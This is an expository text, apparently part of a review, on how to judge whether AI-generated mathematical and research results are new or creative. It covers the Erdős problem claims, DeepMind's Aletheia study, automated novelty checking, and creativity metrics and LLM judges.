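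In *Stepping Back to Progress Forwards*, Jordanous (2014) proposes five standards for judging a method of evaluating creativity: whether its findings are correct, whether they are useful, whether it is faithful to creativity rather than other qualities, whether it is easy to use, and whether it applies to many kinds of system. She asked developers of musical improvisation programs to rate five methods, including SPECS, FACE and Ritchie's criteria, on these standards. To limit bias, she hid the methods' names, randomised their order and collected opinions on correctness and usefulness before explaining how each method worked. The developers were to consider replicability only as one of several factors in their ratings. Having two teams apply the same method to the same program would have measured it directly.

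## How can one check that a result is new?

Ventura's imaginary program RASTER could avoid copying its inspiring set and still output only pictures that already existed. To catch this, an evaluator has to compare each result with a reference corpus, the body of earlier work used to check for newness. For H-novelty, the corpus is in principle everything anyone has ever written. A search can refute a claim of H-novelty by finding a single earlier example, but it can never fully establish the claim, because an example it missed might be in an unscanned journal, in different notation, or inside a more general theorem whose author never spelled out the special case. Boden concedes this with the qualification "so far as we know", but the verdict then depends on who "we" are and how hard we looked.

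### The October 2025 episode

Much of the recent evidence on how such searches fail comes from the thousands of problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed across more than a thousand papers. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them in 2023 on a website that lists each one as open or solved.

According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI posted on 12 October 2025 that GPT-5 Pro had "solved" problem 339 by finding that somebody had solved it 20 years earlier. He put "solved" in quotation marks himself and presented the result as literature search. Scientific American reports that the mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke used ChatGPT in the same way to find lost solutions to nine other problems and partial solutions to 11 more.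 Sellke announced that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems.

Nusca (2025), in *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*, reports that Bloom then called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found papers that Bloom didn't know about, and "open" on his site meant only that he personally was unaware of a solution. Demis Hassabis, head of the rival company Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing. Weil's post disappeared, and OpenAI staff who had spread it apologised.

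The trouble came from replacing "listed as open" with "previously unsolved", which turned a fact about one man's reading into a claim about the whole literature. Nobody disputed the mathematics. GPT-5 had shown that ten solutions would not be new, which is the opposite of what Weil announced.

People also made this mistake after taking some care. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a proof for problem 333 that he and his friend Liam Price had obtained from GPT-5.2. They believed it was the first time a language model had fully solved an Erdős problem that no human had solved. Quanta Magazine reports that within hours another user pointed to a 1977 paper in which Erdős had settled the question. Barreto, who had made this mistake twice, asked everyone on the site to search the literature harder.

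### DeepMind's study of 700 open problems

The correction came from a team led by Google DeepMind, whose own system had found the 1977 paper earlier that month. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) add in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* that the 1977 paper predates the question, so even Erdős apparently missed that his own theorem answered it. Their system, Aletheia, is a mathematics agent built on Gemini Deep Think. From 2 to 9 December 2025, they ran it on all 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open.

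Aletheia's verifier, which checks proofs written in ordinary mathematical language, marked 212 answers as potentially correct. Mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant areas, quickly narrowed these to 27 candidates. A smaller group of specialists then examined the 27 in detail and consulted outside experts when they were unsure whether an answer was new.

The team set aside 12 of the 212 answers as ambiguous and graded the other 200. It found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. But 50 of the 63 solved a version of the problem that Erdős had not intended, often a trivial one. The other 13, or 6.5 per cent of those graded, solved the intended problem.

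The longest and hardest step was finding out whether the solutions already existed and whether they addressed the right question, not checking the proofs. At one stage the team counted nine solutions as new, but when it published the study in January 2026, it counted five as apparently new and eight as already in the literature. Every reduction in the number of new solutions came from checking the literature, not from finding an error in a proof.

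Wouter van Doorn, a frequent commenter on Bloom's site, noticed almost immediately that one of the five apparently new solutions was already known. The part of problem 935 that Aletheia had solved was almost identical to a question in problem 367, and Aletheia's construction was the same as one he had posted there on 20 November 2025, 12 days before the run began. On 5 February 2026 Feng and colleagues reclassified the solution, which left four apparently new and nine already known. The four are problems 652 and 1051, which Aletheia solved outright, and 654 and 1040, which it solved in part. Quanta Magazine gave the same split in August 2026, but it was describing the study, not reporting a new search.

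Feng and colleagues call their classification "an upper bound on novelty". They find it plausible that people discovered the remaining solutions years ago but thought them too unimportant to publish. Some of the known solutions were easy to miss. A remark in a 1981 paper answers problem 1089, though its authors seem not to have known that Erdős had asked the question. Problem 397 is nearly identical to a question that one commenter on an olympiad forum had dismissed as "too easy". That question came from a 2012 test for selecting China's mathematical olympiad team.

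Problems like these were "open" more because they had received little attention than because they were hard. An unsuccessful search for an earlier solution is much better evidence of newness for a famous conjecture, because if hundreds of specialists have worked on a question for decades, someone would probably have noticed an earlier solution.

### Subconscious plagiarism

The nine known solutions are not H-novel, but some of them may be P-novel. In five cases Aletheia identified a solution that was explicitly in the literature. In the other four, problems 397, 659, 935 and 1089, it produced a correct solution and the team later found an earlier one. Feng and colleagues classify these four as independent rediscoveries, which would be evidence of research ability if they were in fact independent.

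To check this, the team searched the logs of Aletheia's reasoning for signs that it had taken the solution directly from the earlier source, and found none. But one cannot tell from a log what the underlying model learned in training. Feng and colleagues use the term "subconscious plagiarism" for an AI system's reproduction of knowledge from its training data without attribution. The term need only mean that the copying leaves no visible trace, not that the system has a subconscious.

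The strength of the evidence varies, as problems 1089 and 935 show. The 1981 paper with the answer to problem 1089 never appears in Aletheia's log, but its sequel appears many times, and Feng and colleagues think subconscious plagiarism very likely. For problem 935, they can rule out copying from van Doorn because he posted his comment after the cutoff date of the model's training data and, according to the log, Aletheia did not open the page. The reclassification therefore removed the claim to H-novelty without weakening the claim to P-novelty. However, the model could have learned most of the argument from a source other than van Doorn, since Feng and colleagues describe it as well known to experts and at the level of a graduate exercise.

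Excluding every possible source is much harder. Even someone with access to the training data would have to recognise the same idea in other words or in an intermediate source. An evaluator also can't rely on the model's citations. In its solution to problem 652, Aletheia cited a theorem from a 1992 paper that the team could not find. A 1998 paper by the same two mathematicians contains a similar theorem with different exponents. The model had evidently retained something close to a real result, but not reliable information about its source.

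Contamination, the presence of a test's answer in training data or search results, is also a matter of degree. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes a spectrum. At one end, a model reproduces a solution that is already in the literature, and towards the other, it applies or recombines known results in ways that can amount to legitimate research. All mathematicians build on known results, so relevant material in the training data should not count against a model unless it included the missing step in the solution.

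Human mathematicians also forget where they came across an idea, and nobody can search their memories either. An evaluator who rejects a model's theorem because it might have come from memory would have to reject many human theorems for the same reason. This difficulty doesn't affect H-novelty, because a literature search works the same way for both kinds of author. For P-novelty, the evaluator can ask both for evidence that the solution was not available anywhere they could have seen it. Such evidence may be easier to get for a model because, unlike a person, it has a training cutoff date.

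### AViD, an automatic novelty checker

Searching the literature took the specialists so long that it is natural to try to automate it. *Beyond Correctness* (Porto, 2026) describes a prototype called AViD Journal. One motive Porto cites is that models in First Proof, a test on unpublished research problems, had translated published proofs line by line without citing them. AViD translates the theorems in a mathematical article into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and returns a verdict on each theorem.

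AViD starts with the test that takes the least compute. It runs six of Lean's automatic proof methods on the theorem, five for up to ten seconds each and the last for up to 30. If any succeeds, AViD classifies the theorem as trivial. This removes statements such as "2 + 2 = 4" and "the sum of four even numbers is even."

AViD then uses a search engine to look for the theorem in Mathlib, a large library of mathematics written in Lean. If the search returns nothing, Lean spends up to 15 seconds looking for a library theorem that proves the statement directly. If that fails too, AViD searches two collections of theorems written in ordinary mathematical prose. TheoremSearch has 9.2 million statements from the preprint server arXiv and seven other sources. Matlas has 8.07 million from textbooks and from journal articles dating back to 1826. AViD discards candidates known to be later than the article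 under test. An LLM judge then compares each remaining candidate with the theorem and classifies it as equivalent, more general, more specific or different.

A theorem that is already in Mathlib may still have a new proof. AViD compares proofs by their premises, which are the lemmas, theorems and definitions they use. It first removes Lean's basic machinery and anything that appears in the theorem's statement, because these would make unrelated proofs look alike. If *P*(*A*) and *P*(*B*) are the remaining premises of two proofs, the Jaccard distance between them is

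*d*(*A*, *B*) = 1 − #(premises in both *P*(*A*) and *P*(*B*)) ÷ #(premises in at least one of them)

The distance is 0 if the proofs use exactly the same premises and 1 if they share none. Porto applied it to two proofs that the square root of 2 is irrational. One uses divisibility by primes, and the other uses the number of times 2 divides a number. The first proof has nine premises, the second has 14, and five appear in both, so there are 9 + 14 − 5 = 18 different premises. The distance is 1 − 5/18 = 13/18, or about 0.72. AViD counts two proofs as different if the distance between them is above 0.5, so it would count these as different. They would have needed to share at least nine of the 18 premises to count as the same.

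Combining the tests gives eight possible verdicts:

| Verdict | Basis |
|---|---|
| New statement | No match in Mathlib or the prose collections |
| New proof | Match in Mathlib, but the proofs are far apart |
| Known in the literature | Equivalent statement in a prose collection, no match in Mathlib |
| Not new (redundant) | Match in Mathlib, and the proofs are close |
| Not new (trivial) | An automatic method proves the statement |
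| Grey zone | More general or more special statement found, so a person must decide |
| Match pending | Match in Mathlib, but no proof available to compare |
| Inconclusive | No premises left to compare in at least one proof |

Porto tested the components on very small samples. The triviality test gave the expected answer for 22 of 24 theorems, and the other two had no clear expected answer. The Mathlib search found a match for all 18 theorems that reached it. But AViD accepts the first result the search engine returns, however poor the match, so the perfect score is weak evidence that the search works.

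The proof distance agreed with Porto's own labels on five pairs of proofs, but only two pairs helped to locate the threshold, and one of those is unreliable. That pair was Euclid's and Euler's proofs that there are infinitely many primes. Most mathematicians would consider these quite different, but in Lean both shrank to a use of the same library theorem. Only two premises remained, one of them shared, which made the distance 0.5. AViD measures the distance between the Lean translations, which may differ from the distance between the ideas.

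Porto tested AViD on real papers that their authors had withdrawn because the results were already known. AViD processed five of these and five comparison papers, and produced Lean versions of seven of the ten. Porto judged four of these versions faithful to the original, all from withdrawn papers, and AViD did not detect the duplication in any of them. The test covered only statements, so AViD never compared proofs from real papers.

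Porto identified three obstacles that would also affect other checkers. The first is that Lean can accept a file that does not mean what the original theorem means. In the first run, all five files were empty, and Lean accepted them because an empty file contains no errors. When Porto required some content, one file defined a "congruent number" as "true", and another stated only one direction of a two-way theorem. Porto concludes that a person has to check the translation. DeepMind had the same problem with 50 answers that were technically correct but addressed the wrong question.

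The second obstacle is coverage, which explains the missed duplicates. The earlier results dated from before electronic preprints, and one was a theorem Hardy and Littlewood proved around 1928. For 12 withdrawn papers, the authors had named the work they duplicated. Porto searched for all 12 works by name in both prose collections and found none of them. A better measure of similarity would not help, because a search cannot return a theorem that is missing from its index.

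The third obstacle is that the checkers themselves are hard to test. When an author withdraws a paper, arXiv removes the source files that AViD needs. Porto looked for the files of 25 withdrawn papers and found none, so other researchers cannot rebuild the test set from arXiv.

### A new theorem, a new proof or a new use of a method

People call a mathematical result "new" for different reasons, and a search that works for one may be useless for another. The most obvious reason is that nobody had proved the theorem before, which is the case theorem search is designed for. With an Erdős problem, however, the question is old, and the evaluator must look for an earlier answer.

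A known theorem can also have a new proof. Feng and colleagues list the AI solution to problem 281 both among results that turned out to be already in the literature and among the novel results of AI systems. Both entries can be correct because, as they note, the AI's solution differs from the published one.

Even specialists can find it hard to tell whether two proofs differ. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra solved three Erdős problems more than once each. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom thought that its six disproofs for problem 74 contained three distinct arguments, its four proofs for problem 126 also contained three, and its two disproofs for problem 1 were essentially the same. They call the question "subtle and subjective" and expect that forming a proper opinion will take time.

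Finally, a result can be new because it applies a known method to a problem on which nobody had used it successfully. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which is about how many pairs in a set of n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine reports that the model used tools from algebraic number theory, a distant field that nobody had successfully applied to this problem.

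Problem 728 is a more modest example. When AI systems solved it in January 2026, Tao wrote that the result was not in the existing literature "to the best of our knowledge", but that people had found similar results with similar proofs. Barreto, who helped solve the problem and co-wrote the DeepMind study, stresses there that the solution closely follows earlier human arguments.

In both cases the model applied known methods to an open problem, and a search for either theorem would show that it is new. The unit distance result seems more original because its method came from a much more distant field. AViD cannot detect this difference. It examines each statement separately, so it misses novelty that comes from combining known results, and Porto acknowledges that it does not capture methods that transfer to other fields.

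To check whether a use of a method is new, an evaluator would have to search for earlier attempts to use it on the same problem or similar ones, many of which failed and were never published. The answer also depends on how broadly the evaluator describes the method. A description as broad as "using algebra in geometry" matches work that is centuries old, while one that includes every detail of the construction will match nothing. Unless the evaluator chooses the level of description before seeing the result, almost any use of a method can count as new or old.

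### Which verdicts last as search improves

"Already known" is the verdict least likely to be overturned by later searches, because once someone has found an earlier proof of the same theorem, better search tools cannot change that. The verdict can still be wrong if the evaluator has misread the evidence. An early version of AViD flagged a 2012 article as a duplicate of a 2018 paper, and it matched three of the seven articles to copies of themselves in the index. A person can correct such errors by checking the dates and the statements.

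The label "new" is much less secure. DeepMind's count of new solutions, for example, fell from nine to four. The fourth test of stability permits such changes. The label "trivial" can change for a different reason. Whether AViD proves a theorem automatically depends on the Lean translation, the proof methods and the time limit. As automatic provers improve, theorems that now count as non-trivial will become trivial, even though nobody has learned anything about their history. An evaluator can prevent this by fixing the software version and the time limit. Proof distances need the same precaution because they depend on which lemmas Mathlib contains.

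An evaluation can avoid overclaiming newness by reporting what the search covered, how it worked and when it took place. The statement "No earlier proof found in these collections by this method on this date" stays true even if an earlier proof turns up later. It is a weaker claim than "new", but a reader can work out how much weaker from how often results of this kind have predecessors and how often the search would find one that exists.

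Nine of DeepMind's 13 solutions had predecessors, so suppose that before any search, the chance that a solution has a predecessor is 0.7. If a search finds existing proofs four times out of five, an unsuccessful search lowers that chance to (0.7 × 0.2) ÷ (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3), or about 0.32. If the collections searched contain none of the likely sources, as with the 12 works that Porto looked for, the chance remains 0.7. The starting chance would be far lower for the Jacobian conjecture, because it is so well known that mathematicians are unlikely to have overlooked a published counterexample.

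## Can originality and surprise be scored automatically?

A literature search can show that an idea is old, but it does not measure how unlikely the idea was or how little reason anyone had to expect it to work. Simonton's formula requires a number for each. Experts are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use software to score ideas. The software either calculates a distance or a probability, or uses an LLM judge, a language model that grades work by a written rubric.

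### Novelty in machine learning competitions

Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Discover?*, turned Boden's P-novelty and H-novelty into scores for AI agents, which are language models that can write, run and revise code. They used ten past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the model that predicts best from a given dataset. The tasks included recognising diseases in photographs of cassava leaves and grading essays. Competitions suit this purpose because each solution gets a numerical score and many participants publish their code.

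The agents used either OpenAI's GPT-5 or the open model Qwen3-32B, and each run lasted up to eight hours and ten "episodes". An episode begins when the agent proposes a plan and ends when its code produces a valid score. To measure P-novelty, the researchers compared each episode with the earlier ones in the same run. A routine change scores 0, recombining parts the agent has already used (combination) scores 1, adding something new within the same approach (exploration) scores 2, doing both scores 3, and a transformational change scores 4. The labels come from Boden, but she treats combination and exploration as different kinds of creativity rather than lower and higher amounts of it.

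Three students with machine learning experience labelled 300 episodes. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.724, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. That is fairly high for a judgement about novelty. The students had trained together on other episodes, their rubric included many examples, and they compared each attempt with fewer than ten others.

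The researchers then checked how well various automatic metrics reproduced the human ranking of the episodes. These are some of the results:

| Metric | How it scores an episode | Correlation with human labels |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge (GPT-5) | Applies the students' rubric to the episode and all earlier ones | 0.732 |
| LLM judge (GPT-OSS-120B, a smaller model) | Same | 0.544 |
| Nearest embedding distance | Distance from the most similar earlier episode | 0.637 |
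| Mean embedding distance | Average distance from all earlier episodes | 0.503 |
| New concepts | Share of the episode's concepts that no earlier episode contained | 0.508 |

An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance between two texts is 1 minus the similarity of their lists. Suppose an episode has similarities of 0.95, 0.6 and 0.4 to three earlier ones. Its nearest distance is 0.05, which correctly shows that it is almost a copy of one of them. Its mean distance is (0.05 + 0.4 + 0.6) ÷ 3 = 0.35, which obscures the copying because the two less similar episodes raise the average.

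The GPT-5 judge also passed several checks. Removing parts of its instructions lowered the correlation to 0.684 at worst, and longer episodes did not get higher scores. It also did not seem to favour its own work, since it scored GPT-5's episodes only 0.13 points higher than a DeepSeek judge did, compared with 0.30 points higher for Qwen's. A correlation of 0.73 is good enough for comparing averages over hundreds of episodes, but the score for any single episode could be far off.

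The larger problem is that the rubric counts an idea as P-novel if it is new within the current run. An agent that replaces ResNet18, a standard image-recognition network, with the larger ResNet50 is credited with exploration, and one that switches from a convolutional network to a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, is credited with a transformational change. GPT-5 already knew all of these architectures from its training. Boden's P-creativity requires an idea to be new to the mind that has it, so ideas learned in training don't qualify. This criterion measures how varied an agent's attempts are, which is useful to know, but an agent could score well by trying textbook methods one after another.

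The two scores also don't preserve the relation between Boden's concepts, in which any idea that is new in history must be new to the person who had it. Bhushan and colleagues rely on this relation when they call P-creativity the more fundamental capacity. But an agent that finds a historically new solution and then repeats it scores 0 for P-novelty the second time, while the solution's H-novelty is unchanged.

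The reference corpus for H-novelty contained every validly scored public solution to the same competition, between 877 and 3,747 per task. A language model first summarised the human and AI solutions in the same style. An embedding search then retrieved the human solutions closest to the agent's, and GPT-5 compared them with the agent's on six dimensions, such as core algorithm and data representation. A dimension counted as new only if the agent's solution differed on it from every human solution retrieved.

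On this scale, which also runs from 0 to 4, GPT-5's solutions averaged 1.42. Gold-medal-standard human solutions averaged 0.74, and Qwen's average was close to that. Yet only 21 per cent of GPT-5's runs reached medal level. Bhushan and colleagues conclude that agents can explore new regions but cannot turn that novelty into better performance.

The comparison with humans needs some care because people submitted the gold-medal solutions after the competition had closed, when they could study what had worked. They had good reason to reuse proven methods, so their low scores are weak evidence of how inventive they could have been. The gap also varied greatly between tasks. On matching phrases from patents, the human average was 0 and GPT-5's was 2.0, but on predicting the pressure in a ventilator, the humans scored 1.86 and GPT-5 scored 0.97.

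In a more revealing comparison, the researchers took code that agents had written for one competition and scored it against human solutions to a competition with a different kind of data. These irrelevant solutions averaged 2.39, well above GPT-5's 1.42. Bhushan and colleagues treat 2.39 as a ceiling and argue that GPT-5's lower score shows its novelty is directed at the task. The gap does rule out that GPT-5 produced only irrelevant code. But the high score for irrelevant solutions also means that the easiest way to raise an H-novelty score is to stop addressing the problem, so the score means little unless one also knows how well the solution works.

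Human annotators checked only the P-novelty judge, not GPT-5's verdicts on H-novelty, which matters more for claims about discovery. The corpus is also limited to Kaggle, so a method from a standard textbook counts as new if no participant published a solution that used it.

### Estimating Simonton's three terms

In *Blind Variation, Selective Retention*, Xu, Zou and colleagues at Stanford (2026) used Simonton's formula to score AI proposals. They hypothesized that a model has more creative ideas when it knows less about the task, because the details draw it towards familiar methods. They tested five models on 12 tasks, including planning spacecraft trajectories and forecasting the activity of neurons in zebrafish. In the main method, the model looked for a paper in a given field and proposed borrowing its central mechanism. In a separate step, it used the full task description to turn the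 proposal into code.

Originality depends on *p*, the probability of producing the idea. The team estimated it by generating 112 proposals under the same conditions and having GPT-5.6 Sol group those that expressed the same idea. If an idea turns up 4 times, *p* is 4/112, or about 0.036, and Simonton's 1 − *p* gives an originality of 0.96. The trouble with this scale is that nearly everything scores close to 1. Even an idea that turns up 10 times gets 0.91. Xu and colleagues therefore used logarithms. With *g* for the number of times the idea appears and *n* for the number of proposals:

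originality = 1 − log *g* ÷ log *n*

For 4 appearances in 112 proposals, this gives 1 − 1.386 ÷ 4.718 = 0.71. An idea that appears once scores 1, and one that appears 10 times scores 0.51. The logarithm spreads the scores out, but it also makes them depend on the number of proposals. If the team had generated 1,120 proposals and found the idea 40 times, *p* would be the same and the unscaled score would still be 0.96, but the logarithmic score would fall to 0.47. A pass mark on this scale is therefore meaningless unless the evaluator also fixes *n*.

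Xu and colleagues say they measure "generative rarity", not novelty relative to the literature. An idea that a model rarely proposes may be standard practice among specialists.

They defined utility as a proposal's improvement over a baseline divided by the best improvement that any proposal achieved in their experiments. If someone later finds a better solution, recalculating will lower the utility of all the earlier proposals, even though the proposals themselves haven't changed. For non-obviousness, GPT-5.6 Luna read the task, the source paper and the proposal and estimated how strongly existing knowledge suggested that the idea would work. It was not given the test result, which removes an obvious source of hindsight bias. However, this estimates *v* from the judge's knowledge, whereas Simonton defined *v* by what the solver knew.

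To vary the information, the team had another model, Claude Opus 5, summarise each task in shorter and vaguer descriptions. One task was to find genes whose activity forms spatial patterns in a tissue. A vague version mentioned neither genes nor tissue. It explained only that samples lay on a grid and that the goal was to rank features by how organised their variation was. The same models then scored as follows:

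| Measure | Limited information | Full information |
|---|---|---|
| Originality, all proposals | 0.955 | 0.926 |
| Non-obviousness, all proposals | 0.713 | 0.609 |
| Utility, top 1 per cent | 0.571 | 0.524 |
| Creativity, top 1 per cent | 0.530 | 0.462 |

The change in non-obviousness is large compared with its standard errors of just over 0.01. The change in creativity is less certain, since its standard errors are about 0.04. The full system also screened proposals before testing them. One of its best programs ranked genes with a technique chemists use to find the lowest-energy path between two states of a molecule. It scored 0.918 on the gene task, compared with 0.853 for the best existing method.

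The more important result for an evaluator may be how much the instructions matter. When the team let the same models look for whichever papers seemed most helpful, the top creativity score was 0.117, less than a quarter of the top score with the best instructions. The top proposals had similar utility (0.530 against 0.571), so almost all of the gap came from originality and non-obviousness. A creativity score therefore measures a model together with its prompt. People wrote the prompt that told the models to borrow from another field, so they deserve part of the credit for the resulting variety.

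The team also had PhD-level researchers check 150 pairs of proposals. They agreed with 84 per cent of the model's decisions to group two proposals together, but with only 73 per cent of its decisions to separate them. If those pairs are typical, the model often splits one idea into several, which makes ideas look rarer than they are. Human ratings of non-obviousness for 150 successful proposals gave the automatic scores moderate support, with a correlation of 0.56. But each of the five researchers rated a different set of 30, so the study couldn't measure how much they would have agreed with one another. Without that, it is hard to know whether 0.56 is poor or about as good as possible.

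### Low probability and change of belief

The most common measure of surprise is Shannon surprise, from information theory. The Shannon surprise of an event is −log₂ *P*, where *P* is the probability a model assigned to it beforehand. An event with a probability of 1/8 has a surprise of 3 bits. The originality score of Xu and colleagues is the same quantity on a different scale. An idea found 4 times in 112 proposals has a Shannon surprise of log₂ 28, or 4.8 bits. Dividing this by 6.8 bits, the surprise of an idea found only once, gives the same originality score as before, 0.71.

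Yang and Tuzhilin (2026), in *Towards Defining, Measuring and Leveraging Creativity in AI Applications*, measure the Shannon surprise of paintings. They convert each painting into an embedding and fit a statistical model that describes earlier paintings as overlapping clusters. A painting far from all the clusters has low probability under the model, and therefore high surprise.

Shannon surprise is also high for noise, because noise is improbable. Each random image drawn by Ventura's imaginary program RASTER has a Shannon surprise of 157,500 bits, one for every pixel, yet nobody learns anything from it. Bhushan and colleagues rejected the measure because an agent's probabilities depend on what is currently in its memory. If the agent tries an approach, loses the record of it and tries it again, the second attempt will look surprising even though it is a repetition.

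Bayesian surprise instead measures how much an observation changes someone's beliefs. If *P* is the probability of each hypothesis before the observation and *Q* is its probability afterwards, the surprise is the sum of *Q* × log₂(*Q* ÷ *P*) over all the hypotheses. Suppose a researcher gives a theory a probability of 0.5, and an experiment raises this to 0.9. The surprise is 0.9 × log₂(0.9 ÷ 0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 ÷ 0.5), or about 0.53 bits. If she had started at 0.1, the same final belief would give 2.54 bits. Bayesian surprise can therefore give extra credit for overcoming active disbelief, which Simonton's *v* cannot. Random noise scores close to zero because it barely changes anyone's beliefs.

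Yang and Tuzhilin cite a 2016 metric by Celso França and colleagues that uses Bayesian surprise to measure novelty, which they think conflates novelty with surprise. They also decided against using Bayesian surprise themselves, because one more example hardly changes beliefs that already rest on a huge collection. That is true of beliefs about what paintings in general look like, but not of a belief about one hypothesis. If a mathematician is 90 per cent sure that a conjecture is true and then verifies a counterexample, her belief changes by log₂(1 ÷ 0.1), or 3.3 bits, however many papers she has read.

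For research, Bayesian surprise therefore seems closer to what people mean by a surprising result. But it requires a record of what somebody believed beforehand, and the score depends on whose beliefs the evaluator records. Language models can supply such beliefs easily, but not always reliably. The benchmark by He and colleagues measures surprise by a model's stated confidence, averaged over its correct answers only. A model that usually reports low confidence in its correct answers will score higher for surprise than an equally able model that reports high confidence in them.

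### A formula tested on chess and paintings

Yang and Tuzhilin wanted one formula for creativity that would work in any field. They began with eight postulates. One is that creativity is above zero only if newness, value and surprise all are. A keyboard with its letters in a new order may be new and useful, but it isn't creative, they argue, because anyone could have expected every possible arrangement. Another is that newness and surprise can come apart, because changing one word of a sentence can turn it into a joke. Their formula is

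*C* = *N*^α × *V*^β × *S*^γ

where *N* is newness, *V* is value and *S* is surprise. It resembles Kim and Runco's weighted version of Simonton's product, but here the exponents come from data. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and ordinary regression can then find the exponents that best reproduce a set of creativity labels in each field.

The chess test used a database of games going back to 1610. A move was new if nobody in the database had played it before. The chess program Stockfish scored the move's value, and its surprise was its distance from the average of earlier moves in the same position. This third kind of surprise is the error of a prediction. Three language models labelled the moves by judging whether chess experts' comments described them as creative. This left 639 moves, 78 per cent of them labelled creative.

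Given one creative and one uncreative move, the formula ranked the creative one higher about 62 per cent of the time, or 64 per cent in a more flexible version, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Yang and Tuzhilin consider this satisfactory for such a difficult task, and compare it with a medical prediction model that scored 60 per cent. An unrelated task is a poor benchmark, though, and the formula is far too weak to decide whether a particular move is creative. The test was also partly circular, because the question to the language models defined creativity as novelty, value and surprise, the same three ingredients that the formula combines.

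For paintings, Yang and Tuzhilin measured value by the highest auction price, adjusted for inflation. No expert comments were available, so language models searched the web and wrote comments on 1,862 works by Käthe Kollwitz, Pierre-Auguste Renoir and Pablo Picasso. Another model converted the comments into creativity scores. The formula predicted these scores with an average error of 0.029. However, the language models had rated most of the works as creative, and when scores are nearly all alike, guessing the average also produces a small error. Yang and Tuzhilin do not report how large that error would be.

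They also repeated the painting test with three different embeddings. Newness and surprise both depend on the embedding, so changing it should have changed the predictions at least slightly. But the basic formula's average error was the same to four decimal places each time, which suggests that newness and surprise contributed almost nothing to the predictions.

The study gives some evidence that newness and surprise are different quantities. Their correlation was 0.48 in chess and 0.30 in painting, so one cannot replace the other. But surprise was measured differently in the two fields, so the two surprise measures may have little in common.

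### Do the metrics agree with one another?

If several metrics all measured originality, they should give similar verdicts on the same work. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, tested this on stories, practical problems and research papers. For research, they took 513 accepted and 513 rejected submissions to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and matched them on the scores reviewers had given for soundness and presentation. The remaining difference should then be mostly in the ideas. The averages were:

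| Metric | What it measures | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity Index | How much of the wording does not appear in a large collection of web text | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Perplexity | How badly a language model predicts the text | 8.62 | 8.50 |
| Template rate | Share of texts that contain a common grammatical pattern (lower is more original) | 54.6% | 63.2% |
| LLM judge | Rubric scores from Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.84 | 2.85 |

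Accepted papers do visibly better than rejected ones only on the template rate, and rejected papers do slightly better on a second measure of grammatical variety. The team also tried a score based on the embedding distances between a paper's main concepts. In a sample of 60 papers, the rejected ones scored higher.

Unusual wording fails to identify original research, since scientists often describe new ideas in standard phrases. Even in fiction, where the Creativity Index did separate human stories from AI ones, the size of the gap depended on the length of the phrases counted. On one reference collection, human stories scored 0.19 higher when the team counted matching phrases of 5 to 7 words, but only 0.09 higher when they counted phrases of 5 to 11 words. The team had also labelled every human story creative and every AI story uncreative, so a metric that only recognised machine-written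 text would have passed the test.

The failure of the LLM judge is more serious, because it read for content. Its scores for the papers' contribution correlated at only 0.159 with human reviewers' scores, and the best of the other models reached 0.234. The judge was also inconsistent. When Lu and colleagues ran the same evaluation three times, it gave the same answer in only 40 per cent of cases. When they asked whether a solution to a practical problem was "unconventional" instead of "conventional", about a fifth of the verdicts contradicted the earlier ones.

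Noisy labels may explain part of this. Conference acceptance is an unreliable sign of originality, and when annotators picked the more creative item from pairs in each dataset, they agreed with the labels 73 per cent of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is also an old model now. But the contrast with Bhushan and colleagues' judge probably also arises because recognising a difference between two documents is much easier than knowing whether anyone has had an idea before. Bhushan and colleagues' judge received all the earlier attempts and a rubric that specified which changes counted, while Lu and colleagues' judge received a paper's introduction and had to rely on its own knowledge of the field.

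LLM judges can also mistake impressive language for original thought. In one case in *Decoupled Analysis-Judging* (2026), an automated method gave an answer high marks for abstract terms such as "algorithmic bias debt", while human judges saw little elaboration and only modest originality.

Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) found far more agreement in *AGC-Bench*. They ran 83 language models on 67 sets of tasks in six areas, including storytelling, humour and science. They then used factor analysis, which tests whether a few underlying quantities can account for many scores. A single factor explained 81.5 per cent of the variation, so models that scored high in one area usually scored high in the others. They also found a single factor when they used only tasks scored by formulas, and again when they used only tasks scored by LLM judges.

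This is compatible with Lu and colleagues' results, because the two studies address different questions. Beaty and colleagues averaged over up to 50 answers per task and many tasks per area, so errors about individual answers largely cancelled out. A metric can therefore rank models reliably and still be wrong about a particular answer, just as an exam can rank students well even if some of its questions are poor. A claim that one AI result contains a new insight depends on a single result, so errors can't cancel out.

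It is also unclear how much of the common factor is creativity. The models' overall creativity scores correlated at 0.62 with a test of general knowledge and at 0.55 with a test of abstract reasoning. Beaty and colleagues show that a common factor remains after they remove the effect of reasoning, so the scores don't just measure reasoning. They also acknowledge that transformational creativity is still hard to assess. Most people mean this kind of creativity when they ask whether AI has had a new insight.

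### Can evaluators freeze the judge?

One objection to all scores of this kind is that they change with the model that produces them. GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B scored the same episodes with the same rubric, but one model's scores tracked human opinion much better than the other's. In AGC-Bench, GPT-4.1-mini was markedly more lenient than the other two judges.

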